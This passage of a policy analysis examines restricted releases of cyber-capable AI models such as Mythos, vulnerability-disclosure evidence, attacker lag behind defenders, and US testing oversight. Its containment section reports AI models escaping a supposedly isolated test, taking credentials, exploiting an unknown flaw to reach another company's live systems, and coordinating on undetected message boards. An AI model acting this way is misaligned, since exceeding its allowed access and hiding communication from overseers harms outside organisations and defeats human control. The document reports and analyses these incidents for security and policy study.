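The theory is also more about building a model than releasing one. A model that never leaves the laboratory threatens a rival at least as much as one with fifty customers. A restricted release tells the rival that the capability exists, but the rival has no good way to measure it because it cannot open an account. Hendrycks and colleagues warn of a similar problem with fortified data centres, where rumours alone could make states fear the worst.

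Yet *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, also gives rivals a reason to welcome restriction. It argues that the great powers share an interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and small pariah states, and it recommends that developers check customers' identities. Shutting out criminals serves both the US and China, but it is harder to persuade Beijing that shutting out Chinese companies does too.

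### Three readings of the same decision

Observers can see a restricted release as a safety measure, the handling of a state asset, or marketing. Woodward and Rogoyski give reasons to take the marketing reading seriously. AI developers need enormous amounts of capital, carry unusually high debt relative to income, and may have no lasting advantage over one another (a leaked 2023 Google memo said they had "no moat"). A company in that position gains from seeming to have the most powerful model, and Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that some announcements of danger might be "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt".

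| | Safety measure | State asset | Marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Defenders whose fixes protect the most people and who can keep the model secure | The state's own agencies, its contractors and favoured allies | Famous companies and large future customers |
| When access widens | When vendors have fixed the worst flaws, safeguards improve, or attackers have similar models anyway | When the government gets something in return, or rivals catch up | When a competitor launches, or exclusivity stops attracting attention |
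| Who decides | The developer or a technical body, using published criteria | The government, perhaps in secret | The developer's commercial managers |

Several of these predictions overlap too much to help tell the three readings apart. If access widens after competitors catch up, every reading can explain it, because the restriction no longer keeps anything from attackers, gives the state an edge, or makes the product exclusive. A partner list full of large American software companies also fits all three readings.

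Who decides on access looks more informative, but governments can also act for safety reasons. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that on 26 June, at the Trump administration's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. OpenAI said the model did not cross the company's risk threshold, but it also cited uncertainty about the risks as a reason for a phased release. The government was choosing the customers, as the state-asset reading predicts, but the stated reason was cybersecurity.

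A better test is how a developer treats a company that is based in a rival state and makes software used worldwide. A developer concerned with safety could reasonably refuse the company access to the model, since the rival government might obtain it too. But flaws in the company's products endanger users everywhere, so the developer should want them fixed. It could run the model on those products itself and report the flaws to the company. *Asymmetry by Design* sketches a similar service, in which the holder of a tightly guarded model tests other organisations' defences for them. A government that regards the model as a state asset might prefer to leave the flaws unfixed and use them. A developer interested only in publicity would have no reason to do the testing unless it made a good announcement.

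### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic already refused to serve customers in China before September 2025. That month, its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to companies controlled by owners in unsupported regions such as China, wherever the companies operate. The ban covers companies that such owners hold more than 50 per cent of, directly or indirectly, according to Daily Tribune's *AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Anthropic said it made the change because companies from restricted regions had been using its services through subsidiaries abroad, and because their governments could compel them to share data or cooperate with intelligence services.

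Anthropic's restriction on Chinese-owned firms was strategic in intent. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) reports that Anthropic wanted to prevent a US adversary from advancing in AI, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly advocated technological sanctions on China. The rule covered Anthropic's services in general, not just those that might help a hacker.

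Anthropic's policy came seven months before Mythos Preview, so it is poor evidence of what the company intended with Project Glasswing. When Glasswing began, the existing rules kept out Huawei and Lenovo without a new decision. A Chinese official reading the partner list in April 2026 would have had trouble telling whether their absence reflected an old company policy or a new American one.

Marketing is a poor explanation for Anthropic's ban on China-controlled firms. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the revenue at stake in the hundreds of millions, which would be expensive publicity, although a reputation for toughness on China may be worth something in Washington. The view that the models are state assets fits the choice of excluded companies, but it doesn't fit the fact that Anthropic imposed the rule itself.

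The safety reading explains the worry about where access might end up. In a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI*, Anthropic feared that such companies might build services that "ultimately serve adversarial military and intelligence services". The safety reading explains the ownership threshold less well. A 51 per cent shareholding is some evidence of who could give a company orders, but not of how well the company guards its systems or how many people depend on its code, which a programme for defenders would check.

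The rule looks most like a private company acting on its own view of national security, which doesn't quite fit any of the three columns. It is a safety policy meant partly to guard against another state. Anthropic and Beijing could both describe it accurately and still disagree about whether it was hostile.

### A shortage of chips

Suppose a developer has only enough chips for fifty customers and turns everyone else away for that reason alone. This doesn't seem to be what happened with Mythos 5, but it is a useful limiting case because the developer has no strategic intent. Its fifty customers can still repair their code before others do, so companies in excluded countries are no better off than if the developer had meant to exclude them. Foreign governments may well suspect that it did, since they can see the list of partners but not how many chips are free. Woodward and Rogoyski describe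 material shortages of AI chips and memory, which would make the explanation believable but would also let a developer use it to hide a strategic motive.

If a developer restricted access because it was short of computing capacity, it would choose customers largely by price, widen access when new data centres opened, and disregard customers' nationality. An excluded country could test the claim of a shortage by offering to supply the chips. A developer that was short only of machines would be tempted to accept. A refusal would mean it had another reason, though that might only be fear that someone would steal the model's weights. A shortage can also lead a government to intervene, as the White House's concern about computing capacity did, because somebody has to choose who goes without.

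### David Sacks and the "cyber weapon"

David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, told a podcast that Amodei had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos", AsiaOne reported. Sacks also said that Amodei got everyone really worried and that there was "some truth to it", in the sense that the model had advanced cyber capabilities.

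Sacks was paraphrasing Amodei on a podcast, perhaps unfairly, and his remark does not officially classify Mythos. It is also weak evidence about the model, which independent testers have measured directly. The remark describes an executive alarming officials about his own product, which fits the marketing story, but it also comes from a presidential adviser who calls the product a weapon and half agrees with that description, which fits the state-asset story.

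Sacks's description of the model as a weapon is much stronger as evidence of perception. A foreign analyst wants to know how people close to the president think about the model, because they may influence who gets it. Calling something a weapon also implies that allies will have to ask for it and that rivals will never receive it. The analyst could decide that Sacks was just blaming Anthropic for the government's extra scrutiny, but it would be risky to tell a defence ministry to ignore him.

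### An excluded state that cannot test the model

A government whose companies cannot buy a restricted model might know from announcements and published tests that the model exists and is good at finding security flaws. But because it cannot run the model, it would not know how well its own networks would hold up. It could speed up its own AI development, restrict access to its own best models in turn, or negotiate.

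If the government believes that the restriction is a safety measure, its best reply is to negotiate. It can ask for reports of flaws in the software its people use, and for a clear statement of when access will widen. It also makes sense for the government to restrict its own strongest models, because they could help the same criminals. A crash programme would be expensive, and the government may get the same capabilities without one.

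A government that sees a restricted model as a state asset expects the owner either to use the model against it or to demand political concessions in return for access. It should speed up its own development and restrict access to what it builds, both to protect the work and to have something to trade. It can delay negotiating until it has a stronger bargaining position, unless it can already threaten the other side's data centres, in which case Hendrycks and colleagues think it could demand inspections immediately.

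If a rival government thinks the restricted release is just marketing, it should do very little. Its developers can keep selling their models, or publishing the weights, and win the customers that the restricted programme turned away. They would lose those customers if they copied the restriction, and negotiating would mean making political concessions over a product that the government considers overrated.

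In practice the government will be unsure, so the size of the possible loss matters more than the most likely interpretation. Suppose it loses 1 unit by speeding up, and 20 by not speeding up if the model really is a state asset. Speeding up is worthwhile once the government puts the chance of a state asset above 1 in 20, because 0.05 × 20 = 1. A government that was 90 per cent sure the release was a safety measure or a sales campaign would still speed up, and one remark like Sacks's could push an unworried government above the threshold. These invented figures assume that speeding up removes the danger completely, but the reasoning holds whenever the loss a government fears is many times what it loses by preparing.

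If the other side takes the acceleration as hostile and speeds up in turn, the true loss from accelerating rises from 1 unit to 10. The excluded government should then accelerate only if it thinks the state-asset reading is more likely than not. It may not account for this loss properly, since the reaction comes later and depends on somebody else's judgement. Other states may also misread a copied restriction, because a state that restricts its models to keep them from criminals looks, from abroad, just like one that is hiding a weapon. The options can overlap in practice, as when Z.ai restricted GLM-5.3 on the way to publishing its weights.

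Letting the excluded state test the model may not solve this, although hosting makes it technically possible. A realistic test would use the state's own code, which would show the developer where that code was weak. A test on other people's code might give the state working exploits against them. The developer could also provide a weaker version of the model for the test. Hendrycks and colleagues propose AI inspectors that would examine a project on site and report only whether it complied with its declared limits, but they call the idea speculative.

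Reporting flaws to companies in the excluded state would be simpler and might be more convincing, because a government that wanted to exploit those flaws would lose the chance. But a developer could report ninety flaws and withhold the ten most useful, and the excluded state would have no way to count the ones withheld.

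## The head start for defenders

The main argument for restricted release is that it gives defenders a head start: a period in which they have a capability that attackers do not yet have. They can use it to search their own software, fix what they find and leave less for attackers to use later. The argument has four premises:

1. Defenders find flaws faster with the model than without it.
2. They can fix those flaws before attackers use them.
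3. Attackers have no equally capable model of their own in the meantime.
4. The restriction holds, so attackers do not get the restricted model itself.

Each of these can be partly true. Attackers might match the model at one skill but trail badly at another, or vendors might fix the worst flaws but never fix the rest. The evidence is therefore mostly useful for estimating the size of the head start.

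### Mosk's study of Project Glasswing

The most detailed evidence that defenders find more flaws comes from Mosk's working paper of November 2026. Vendors and researchers publish software flaws in a common register, each with a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier. Mosk collected all 176,384 entries published between January 2024 and October 2026, added 720 flaws that appear only in China's national database, and matched each flaw to the firms whose products it affects.

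He wanted to know what early access to Mythos Preview did for 13 firms: Glasswing's twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. Comparing those firms before and after April would not be enough, since AI tools were improving for everybody. Mosk therefore compares them with 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo down to small router makers, which could not join at any point because of Anthropic's ownership rules. He measures how much more the Glasswing firms' disclosures grew than the Chinese firms' did, a method that economists call difference-in-differences. The equation is

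log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access + error

where N is the number of flaws in a firm's products published that month, and access equals 1 for a Glasswing firm from the month it joined. The firm effects absorb lasting differences, such as Microsoft's having far more flaws to report than a router maker. The month effects absorb anything that affected all firms at once. What remains is β, the extra growth that came with access.

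From the six months before the launch to the six months after it, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms' (β = 0.784, and e^0.784 ≈ 2.2). That is around 36 more flaws per firm each month, on a starting average of 29.

Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times their earlier level, and disclosures of flaws that an attacker can exploit over a network without an account roughly doubled. Disclosures of missing permission checks and other weaknesses that no automatic test can confirm rose by a similar proportion, so the increase was not limited to the memory flaws that AI finds most easily.

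Mosk found evidence against the possibility that the Glasswing firms had simply published a backlog of old reports. Their median time from reserving an identifier to publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than three months did not rise relative to the Chinese firms. Vendors sometimes reserve an identifier only when the fix is ready, so this does not show how quickly they worked.

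It is less clear how much of the rise came from Mythos. Flaws credited to a firm's own security team went from about 4 a month to 32, as one would expect if Mythos was finding them, but these account for only about a third of the increase. Reports from outside the affected firm rose from 18 a month to 54, and most of the researchers behind them had no access to Mythos. Some may have worked for another Glasswing partner, since Mosk counts a finder as internal only at the firm whose product has the flaw. Others may have been newcomers using good public models, as most of the outside increase came from people with no credited finds in 2024.

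### How well the estimate holds up

Mosk's result holds up in most of his checks. Disclosures by the two groups showed no clearly different trends before the launch, and pretending that the launch happened a year earlier gives an effect close to zero. β stays between 0.691 and 0.872 when any one Glasswing firm is left out. Ordinary statistical tests can be overconfident with only 13 treated firms, but the odds of a chance result are still below one in 200 under methods designed for few treated groups.

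Chinese law requires vendors in China to report flaws to a ministry within two days, and a more specific worry is that the state could have told them to publish less after April. But disclosures of flaws in Chinese products rose from about 157 a month to 193, and more independent researchers were credited with finding them. Mosk also added Russian firms to the comparison, which did not change the result. This is hardly a separate test, because the nine Russian firms contributed only ten flaws in total.

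Other checks give smaller effects. The increase is about 90% when the comparison group is only the 27 best-known Chinese technology firms. It is about 40%, and only weakly significant, when the group is 26 large firms outside China, such as Oracle, Intel and several banks. The second comparison stops in May because some of the 26 may have joined Glasswing in June. The effect against Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months, at roughly 27% and 68%, so the 40% figure may mostly reflect the shorter period.

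The third check adjusts for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February and Chinese firms also could not use. With this adjustment, Mosk's estimate of the Mythos effect falls to about 63%. That is probably too low, because the launch partners were already using Mythos in March and the adjusted calculation counts any effect that month as Opus's.

Early access very likely raised disclosures substantially, but the estimate that they "more than doubled" comes from a comparison with one group, whose members were mostly much smaller and had weaker AI tools. Disclosures also rose outside the launch partners. Oracle, one of the 26, published about 28 flaws a month before April and over 700 a month from June to September. Anthropic did not name the organisations that joined in June, so it is impossible to tell whether Oracle was using Mythos or something else.

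### Outside researchers moved to other code

Large vendors run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Those outsiders earn less if a vendor's own team finds the flaws first. Mosk followed 7,237 researchers who were credited with at least one flaw in 2024 and did not work for a Glasswing firm. After the launch, a researcher who had previously worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code than one with no such history would have, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other vendors outside China. Such researchers were no more likely to stop reporting altogether.

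This is good news for firms left out of the programme, since skilled people began searching their code instead. But the drop is small, at about one fewer Glasswing flaw every two years for the 981 researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing code. It may also be part of a decline that began in 2025. And it applies only to researchers already active in 2024, while reports to the Glasswing firms from outsiders as a whole tripled.

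### Fewer exploited flaws, or more disclosed ones?

Mosk then looked for evidence that attackers were worse off, using two catalogues of flaws with public evidence of attacks. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. Afterwards that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to Chinese firms.

The number of exploited flaws did not measurably change, so the fall in the share of flaws exploited does not show that attacks dropped. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. With 13 firms disclosing 29 flaws each, or about 380 altogether, 6.5 is 1.7% of the total. If the firms disclose 760 and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share falls below 0.9%. Mosk recognises this and calls the decline "suggestive rather than established".

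The same applies to zero-days. The share of flaws already under attack when published fell by about 70%, while the number of such flaws stayed near four a month. Flaws that a model finds by reading code are, almost by definition, not discovered because someone was exploiting them. Adding many of these flaws lowers the zero-day share even if the model never finds a flaw before an attacker does.

The figures ease the fear that disclosing so many flaws would give attackers new ways in. Exploitation did not rise with the additional flaws, even though a widely used scoring system rated them just as likely to attract attacks as earlier ones, and public exploit code appeared for them at about the usual rate compared with the other large firms. Attackers may have had more flaws than they could use.

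The figures also don't rule out a real benefit. Attacks are so rare in the data that Mosk could have missed a moderate change in either direction. In the comparison with Chinese firms, attackers exploited 59 Glasswing flaws and 8 Chinese ones within three months. Evidence of attacks on Chinese products appears a median of 175 days after publication, compared with the day of publication for Glasswing firms. Before the launch, attackers had already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September, so any reduction would take time to appear.

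### Why disclosure counts are not security

The number of disclosed flaws doesn't show how many remain. Removing 500 flaws from a program that has 600 makes it far safer, while removing 500 from one that has 50,000 makes little difference, and nobody knows how many flaws Windows or Chrome contains. Programmers also add flaws as they write new code. A vendor can raise its count by disclosing minor flaws it used to fix quietly, or lower it by not disclosing serious ones.

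The value of a fix also depends on whether an attacker would have found the flaw. Mythos discovered a 27-year-old flaw in the networking code of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*. If no attacker had noticed it in 27 years, perhaps none ever would have with the old tools, and fixing it would achieve little as long as attackers had only those. Attackers with a model like Mythos can find the flaw as easily as the defenders did, so it has to be fixed before they get one.

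### Getting flaws fixed

A model that finds flaws quickly may only create a backlog of flaws to fix. Mosk looked for signs of this in reports from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes outsiders' findings to vendors and records when each vendor ships a fix. Glasswing firms did not become slower than other vendors to ship fixes after the launch, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions such as Debian and Ubuntu, whose security teams did not have Mythos, still passed on fixes for Glasswing flaws in a median of one day.

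Keeping up their old speed would still leave Glasswing firms slow, because before the launch they had fixed only 28% of the Zero Day Initiative's reports within 90 days. Those reports came from outsiders, but a vendor may well move faster on a critical flaw that its own team has found.

The larger doubt is about undisclosed flaws. Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within a month, and most were still undisclosed. Mosk's main estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms. At that rate, disclosing the first month's findings would take 21 months. The 13 firms later sped up, publishing about 1,900 flaws a month from June to September, compared with 340 before the launch. Even if every extra disclosure came from that backlog, clearing it would take more than six months. The comparison is rough because the 10,000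 flaws came from all the partners, not just these 13, but it supports Woodward and Rogoyski's suggestion that the immediate problem may be models finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

The whole process, from finding flaws to fixing them, can work on a small scale. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and CERT-EU, which handles security incidents at EU institutions, used an OpenAI model to examine an EU project's code. Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités* reports that they found four flaws, one of them high-risk, and that all four now have fixes. The worst was in an open-source program for tracking vulnerabilities. The program did not check whether someone had already used an account-recovery link, so an attacker could reuse it to reset the password and take over the account.

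Models also produce wrong answers, and checking their output takes time. Poland's computer emergency team used OpenAI models to look for flaws in the operating system of MikroTik routers, then tested each suspected flaw on real equipment before publishing six. A specialist team can handle a handful of flaws, but not ten thousand, even if nearly every one is genuine.

Once a vendor releases a fix, anyone who uses its software can benefit. A hospital running Windows, in China or elsewhere, gets Microsoft's fixes whether or not it has access to Mythos. Techzine reports that Glasswing partners may also share what they find with outside security teams, regulators and open-source maintainers. But excluded organisations lose the chance to use Mythos to search code that no partner has reason to examine, such as their own internal systems.

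The customer still has to install the fix. Once a fix is published, attackers know where to look, and Mosk cites earlier research in which attacks on a flaw rose by several orders of magnitude after disclosure. ExploitBench tests how well models turn patches into exploits, and as models get better at this, slow customers have less time to install the fix. Mosk's data do not show the damage so far. Only five Glasswing flaws from the launch period were first attacked in the 90 days after disclosure. But his data do not show when users installed their patches, so they cannot be used to determine how many machines remained vulnerable.

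### How far behind attackers are

The length of the head start depends mostly on open-weight models, because attackers can use them unsupervised. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

AISI measures the gap by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and counting the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. On AISI's 32-step corporate network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of nearly seven months. AISI puts less weight on the second figure because it has far fewer test networks than short tasks.

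The open models were also cheaper to run. A full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. DeepSeek's model did much worse on the network, but at that price an attacker can afford many failed attempts.

None of these comparisons includes Mythos Preview. AISI warns that the lag does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. If they repeat it after the usual lag, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. Whether open models catch up may also depend on the skill. In July, the open-weight Kimi K3 finished the 32-step network once in ten attempts but achieved arbitrary code execution on none of ExploitBench's 41 flaws.

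Closed competitors caught up faster. OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 on 23 April, about two weeks after Mythos Preview, and it performed about as well on much of AISI's testing. Keeping such capabilities from attackers, which was the purpose of withholding Mythos, then depended partly on GPT-5.5's safeguards. Defenders kept a lead of months over attackers stopped by the safeguards, but had hardly any lead on those tasks over attackers who could get round them, though they still led in building exploits.

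Many attackers don't need the best model. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the AI-assisted campaigns seen by then used familiar weaknesses: systems without the latest patches, default passwords, and services exposed to the internet by mistake. Restricting a model's release does little to fix these. In November 2026 the European Commission confirmed that an AI-assisted attack had disrupted some of its services (Arghire, 2026, *European Commission Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattack Disrupted Services*). It took services offline to contain the attack and found no evidence of a data breach. The attack would be evidence against the defenders' head start only if the attackers' model was about as good as the restricted ones, or if an ordinary model was enough.

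### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how the length of the lead and the speed of repair combine. Suppose defenders find the remaining flaws at a rate of 20% a month, and each fix takes one month. The share of flaws they close before attackers catch up is then

share closed = 1 − exp(−0.2 × (lead − 1))

with the lead in months. At a steady rate of 20%, the share of flaws still unfound after t months is exp(−0.2t). The formula subtracts one month from the lead because a flaw found in the final month will not have a fix in time.

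With a lead of four months, defenders have three useful months of searching. Since exp(−0.6) is 0.55, they close about 45% of the flaws. With seven months they have six useful months, exp(−1.2) is 0.30, and they close about 70%. (Removing exactly 20% of the remaining flaws at the end of each month would give slightly higher figures, 49% and 74%.)

The 20% is invented, because nobody knows how many flaws there are to find. The calculation also assumes that:

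- no new flaws appear while defenders are searching;
- every flaw is equally easy to find, so the search never slows down;
- fixing always takes the same time, however many flaws arrive at once;
- every user installs every fix immediately;
- attackers find none of these flaws during the lead, then match the defenders overnight.

Most of these assumptions flatter the defenders. Fixing time may be the most important, given how few reports the Glasswing firms had been fixing within 90 days. Keeping everything else the same gives:

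| Time to fix a flaw | Closed with a four-month lead | Closed with a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 45% | 70% |
| Two months | 33% | 63% |
| Three months | 18% | 55% |

In this model, fixing flaws a month sooner helps exactly as much as keeping the lead a month longer. A developer has little control over how fast its competitors in other countries improve, but it can pay for more people to check and repair code. Funding open-source maintainers may therefore add as much to the head start as a stricter access list would.

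Closing 70% of flaws can also reduce the risk of a break-in by much less than 70%, because an attacker often needs only one. If a system has ten flaws, any of which would let an intruder in, and each has an independent 70% chance of being closed, the chance that at least one remains is about 97%. Closing flaws helps more where an attacker has to use several in a row, as in a modern browser, because closing one can stop the whole attack. Defenders also gain by fixing the worst flaws first, which the formula does not account for.

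### The software around the model

Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, object that what a model can do also depends on the software around it. This software, called a scaffold or harness, gives the model tools, divides up the work and checks the results. If a good enough harness makes up for a weaker model, withholding the strongest model gives defenders less of a lead than a comparison of the models alone suggests.

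To test the idea, they built a system around a very small model and gave it a short program containing nine planted flaws. The complete system found all nine. Without the hand-designed parts, the model could not trigger any of the flaws, although it pointed to two of the faulty lines. Nearly all the success had come from the surrounding software, or harness. They also cite another group's research in which changing only the harness raised a model's success rate on a set of tasks from about 20% to 80%.

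The experiment is weak evidence about Mythos. Riegler and colleagues acknowledge that they improved their system against the same nine flaws they used to test it, and they did not try a larger model. So the experiment can't show how well an ordinary model would do in a real browser with a clever harness, which defenders can also build, or how much better a stronger model would do with the same harness.

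One reply to this result is that if a small model achieves almost nothing without months of expert work on its harness (the system around it), most attackers who lack a frontier model also lack the capability. Riegler and colleagues accept this for the typical attacker, but answer that policy mainly targets states and organised criminals, who have experts, and that a harness becomes available to everyone once somebody publishes it.

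They also accept that restrictions give defenders time, and call them necessary but not sufficient. They think restrictions delay only particular attacks on particular products, which is less than people in the policy debate tend to assume. Their argument also supports restricting a new model, because a developer's own tests show only what its own harness could get out of the model, and an outsider with a better harness might get more. A developer that can't tell how capable its model is has good reason to begin with a small group of users it can watch.

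### Whether the restriction holds

Defenders lose their head start over any attacker who obtains the restricted model. An attacker could copy the model's weights, but it might be easier to get access through an approved customer, by stealing an employee's login or recruiting the employee. Each organisation that joined Glasswing gave attackers another possible target.

Mosk assumes that attackers had no access to Mythos Preview, and his explanation of the exploitation figures depends on that assumption. A note under one of his charts mentions "the leak of the model" in March 2026, but he presumably means that news of the model leaked, since otherwise he would be contradicting himself. A lack of public reports of stolen access would not show that none had occurred. An intruder using Mythos through a partner's account would try to look like an ordinary member of the security team, and Anthropic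 and the partner might not notice for months.

The findings need protection as well as the model. With thousands of undisclosed flaws waiting for fixes, the partners' internal bug trackers are a valuable target for attackers. Letting partners share findings helps outside maintainers repair their code, but it also means more people know about a flaw before the fix is ready.

In 2026, models that nobody had stolen or released attacked outside companies. OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its most capable models had broken out of a test. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the models were running with reduced safeguards in an environment that OpenAI believed was isolated. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's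 release* (2026) reports that OpenAI later revealed its agents had coordinated on undetected message boards for months before the intrusion. Anthropic said in July that its models had hacked three organisations, and Meta reported a similar incident in August.

Much of the press said OpenAI's models had gone rogue. Woodward and Rogoyski reject the phrase because it draws attention away from the people who switched off the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. They argue that the models followed their instructions to find complicated routes through a computer system, and that nobody had enforced a boundary.

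An access list could not have prevented these breaches, because it controls which customers can use a model, and the developers were running the models themselves. Testing a model for dangerous skills may be among the riskier things a developer does with it, since the test often requires weakening safeguards and telling the model to attack. Woodward and Rogoyski complain that regulators focus on the terms of public release and give too little attention to how organisations run and contain their models. Every approved partner that lets Mythos attack a copy of its own network must contain the model just as carefully, because a mistake in isolating the copy could let the model into another organisation's network.

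## Governments as testers and users

Government agencies were among the organisations running these models before the public could. An agency can test a model before release to learn what malicious users might do with it. It can also use the model for defence, by searching the state's own systems for flaws, or for intelligence or attack, by breaking into other parties' systems.

Testing is the best documented of these uses because developers and testers publish some of the results. Most public knowledge of defensive use comes from unnamed officials talking to reporters, and almost nothing is publicly known about use for intelligence or attack. Outsiders also have difficulty telling defence from attack because both begin with the same search for flaws.

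### What the testing bodies can demand

The American testing body, CAISI, and its British counterpart, AISI, work with developers' consent. CAISI first reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. On 5 May 2026 it announced similar agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements.

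Under these agreements, CAISI gets models before public release so it can judge what threat they pose to national security. Both bodies have also tested models with the safeguards switched off, which shows what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards.

Neither CAISI nor AISI can make a developer hand over a model, delay a release or fix a fault. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI, and that AISI has no direct regulatory powers. The two bodies can persuade the developer in private, advise officials who do have powers, or publish their findings.

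AISI seems to have done better on all of these. It has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. The reports that OpenAI and Anthropic released with GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI, although developers choose what to disclose, so CAISI may have found some too. AISI also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI.

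CAISI had several setbacks in 2026. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. CAISI then deleted its May announcement within days of posting it. Gold's *‘It feels like early COVID’* cites sources who said the White House had asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with a coming executive order. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented that order, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Despite the pause, CAISI and AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July.

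By November CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it still had no permanent leader. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026) reports that it had stopped publishing its research. Its staff had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A testing body with no legal powers depends heavily on publication, because developers can ignore private advice with little consequence.

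### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026. Its third section gave a group of departments 60 days to create a classified set of tests and a voluntary review scheme.

The tests measure "advanced cyber capabilities", and a model that passes a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The order gives no public figure for the threshold and does not use a model's size or cost as a criterion. It covers only cyber skills, so a model that could help design a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

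Under the voluntary scheme, a developer can ask whether its model is covered. It can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners.

The text places this earlier than the review before public release that news reports have often described. In a programme like Project Glasswing, the government would receive the model before the first companies did, possibly months before the public. The word "other" also implies that the government is one of the trusted partners, so it would receive the model to use as well as to examine.

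Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that gave the government two days would still be within the terms. The developer also doesn't have to wait for a verdict. The government's access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, security and use, but the order doesn't specify them, so the public can't tell whether an agency may use the model for its own operations during the review.

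The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". There is no provision for publishing them or giving them to Congress or allied governments.

An earlier plan included a 90-day review, according to Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*. The final order expressly bars using its review scheme to create a mandatory licence or clearance for new models. Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck, quoted in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, calls voluntary review "the legal ceiling on executive AI review without Congress", because existing national-security law offers no obvious basis for forcing a company to submit a model.

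Mondaq suggests that taking part may be close to mandatory in practice, since a developer that refuses risks national-security scrutiny. The June directive, which came ten days after the order, makes this more believable, because a government that can use export controls to take a model off the market has plenty of influence over a company that refuses to show it a new model.

### A review scheme the public cannot read

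The administration finished the scheme in August but did not publish it. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies went to Washington on 4 August to review a draft. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

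Federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the undisclosed scheme by early September, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the scheme was still secret on 10 September. Gold's sources said that even AI companies were unsure which types of model it covered.

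There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests themselves secret, because developers could train their models on published questions and a rival intelligence service could learn which attacks the NSA thinks feasible. Those reasons don't explain why the procedure is also secret, since an attacker gains nothing useful from knowing how a company can dispute a decision or which officials read the results. Some people in Washington told Gold that the administration wants to stay flexible because fixed rules would soon be out of date, but it could publish the rules and revise them.

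Mingyan Liu, writing in October in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), criticises the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. Liu also objects that the order has no published criteria for trusted partners, so nobody can check whether an organisation deserved early access.

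The first criticism is slightly overstated, because the order has the Treasury and CISA design the tests along with the NSA. The NSA director still makes the final decision, though, and the officials he must consult cannot overrule him.

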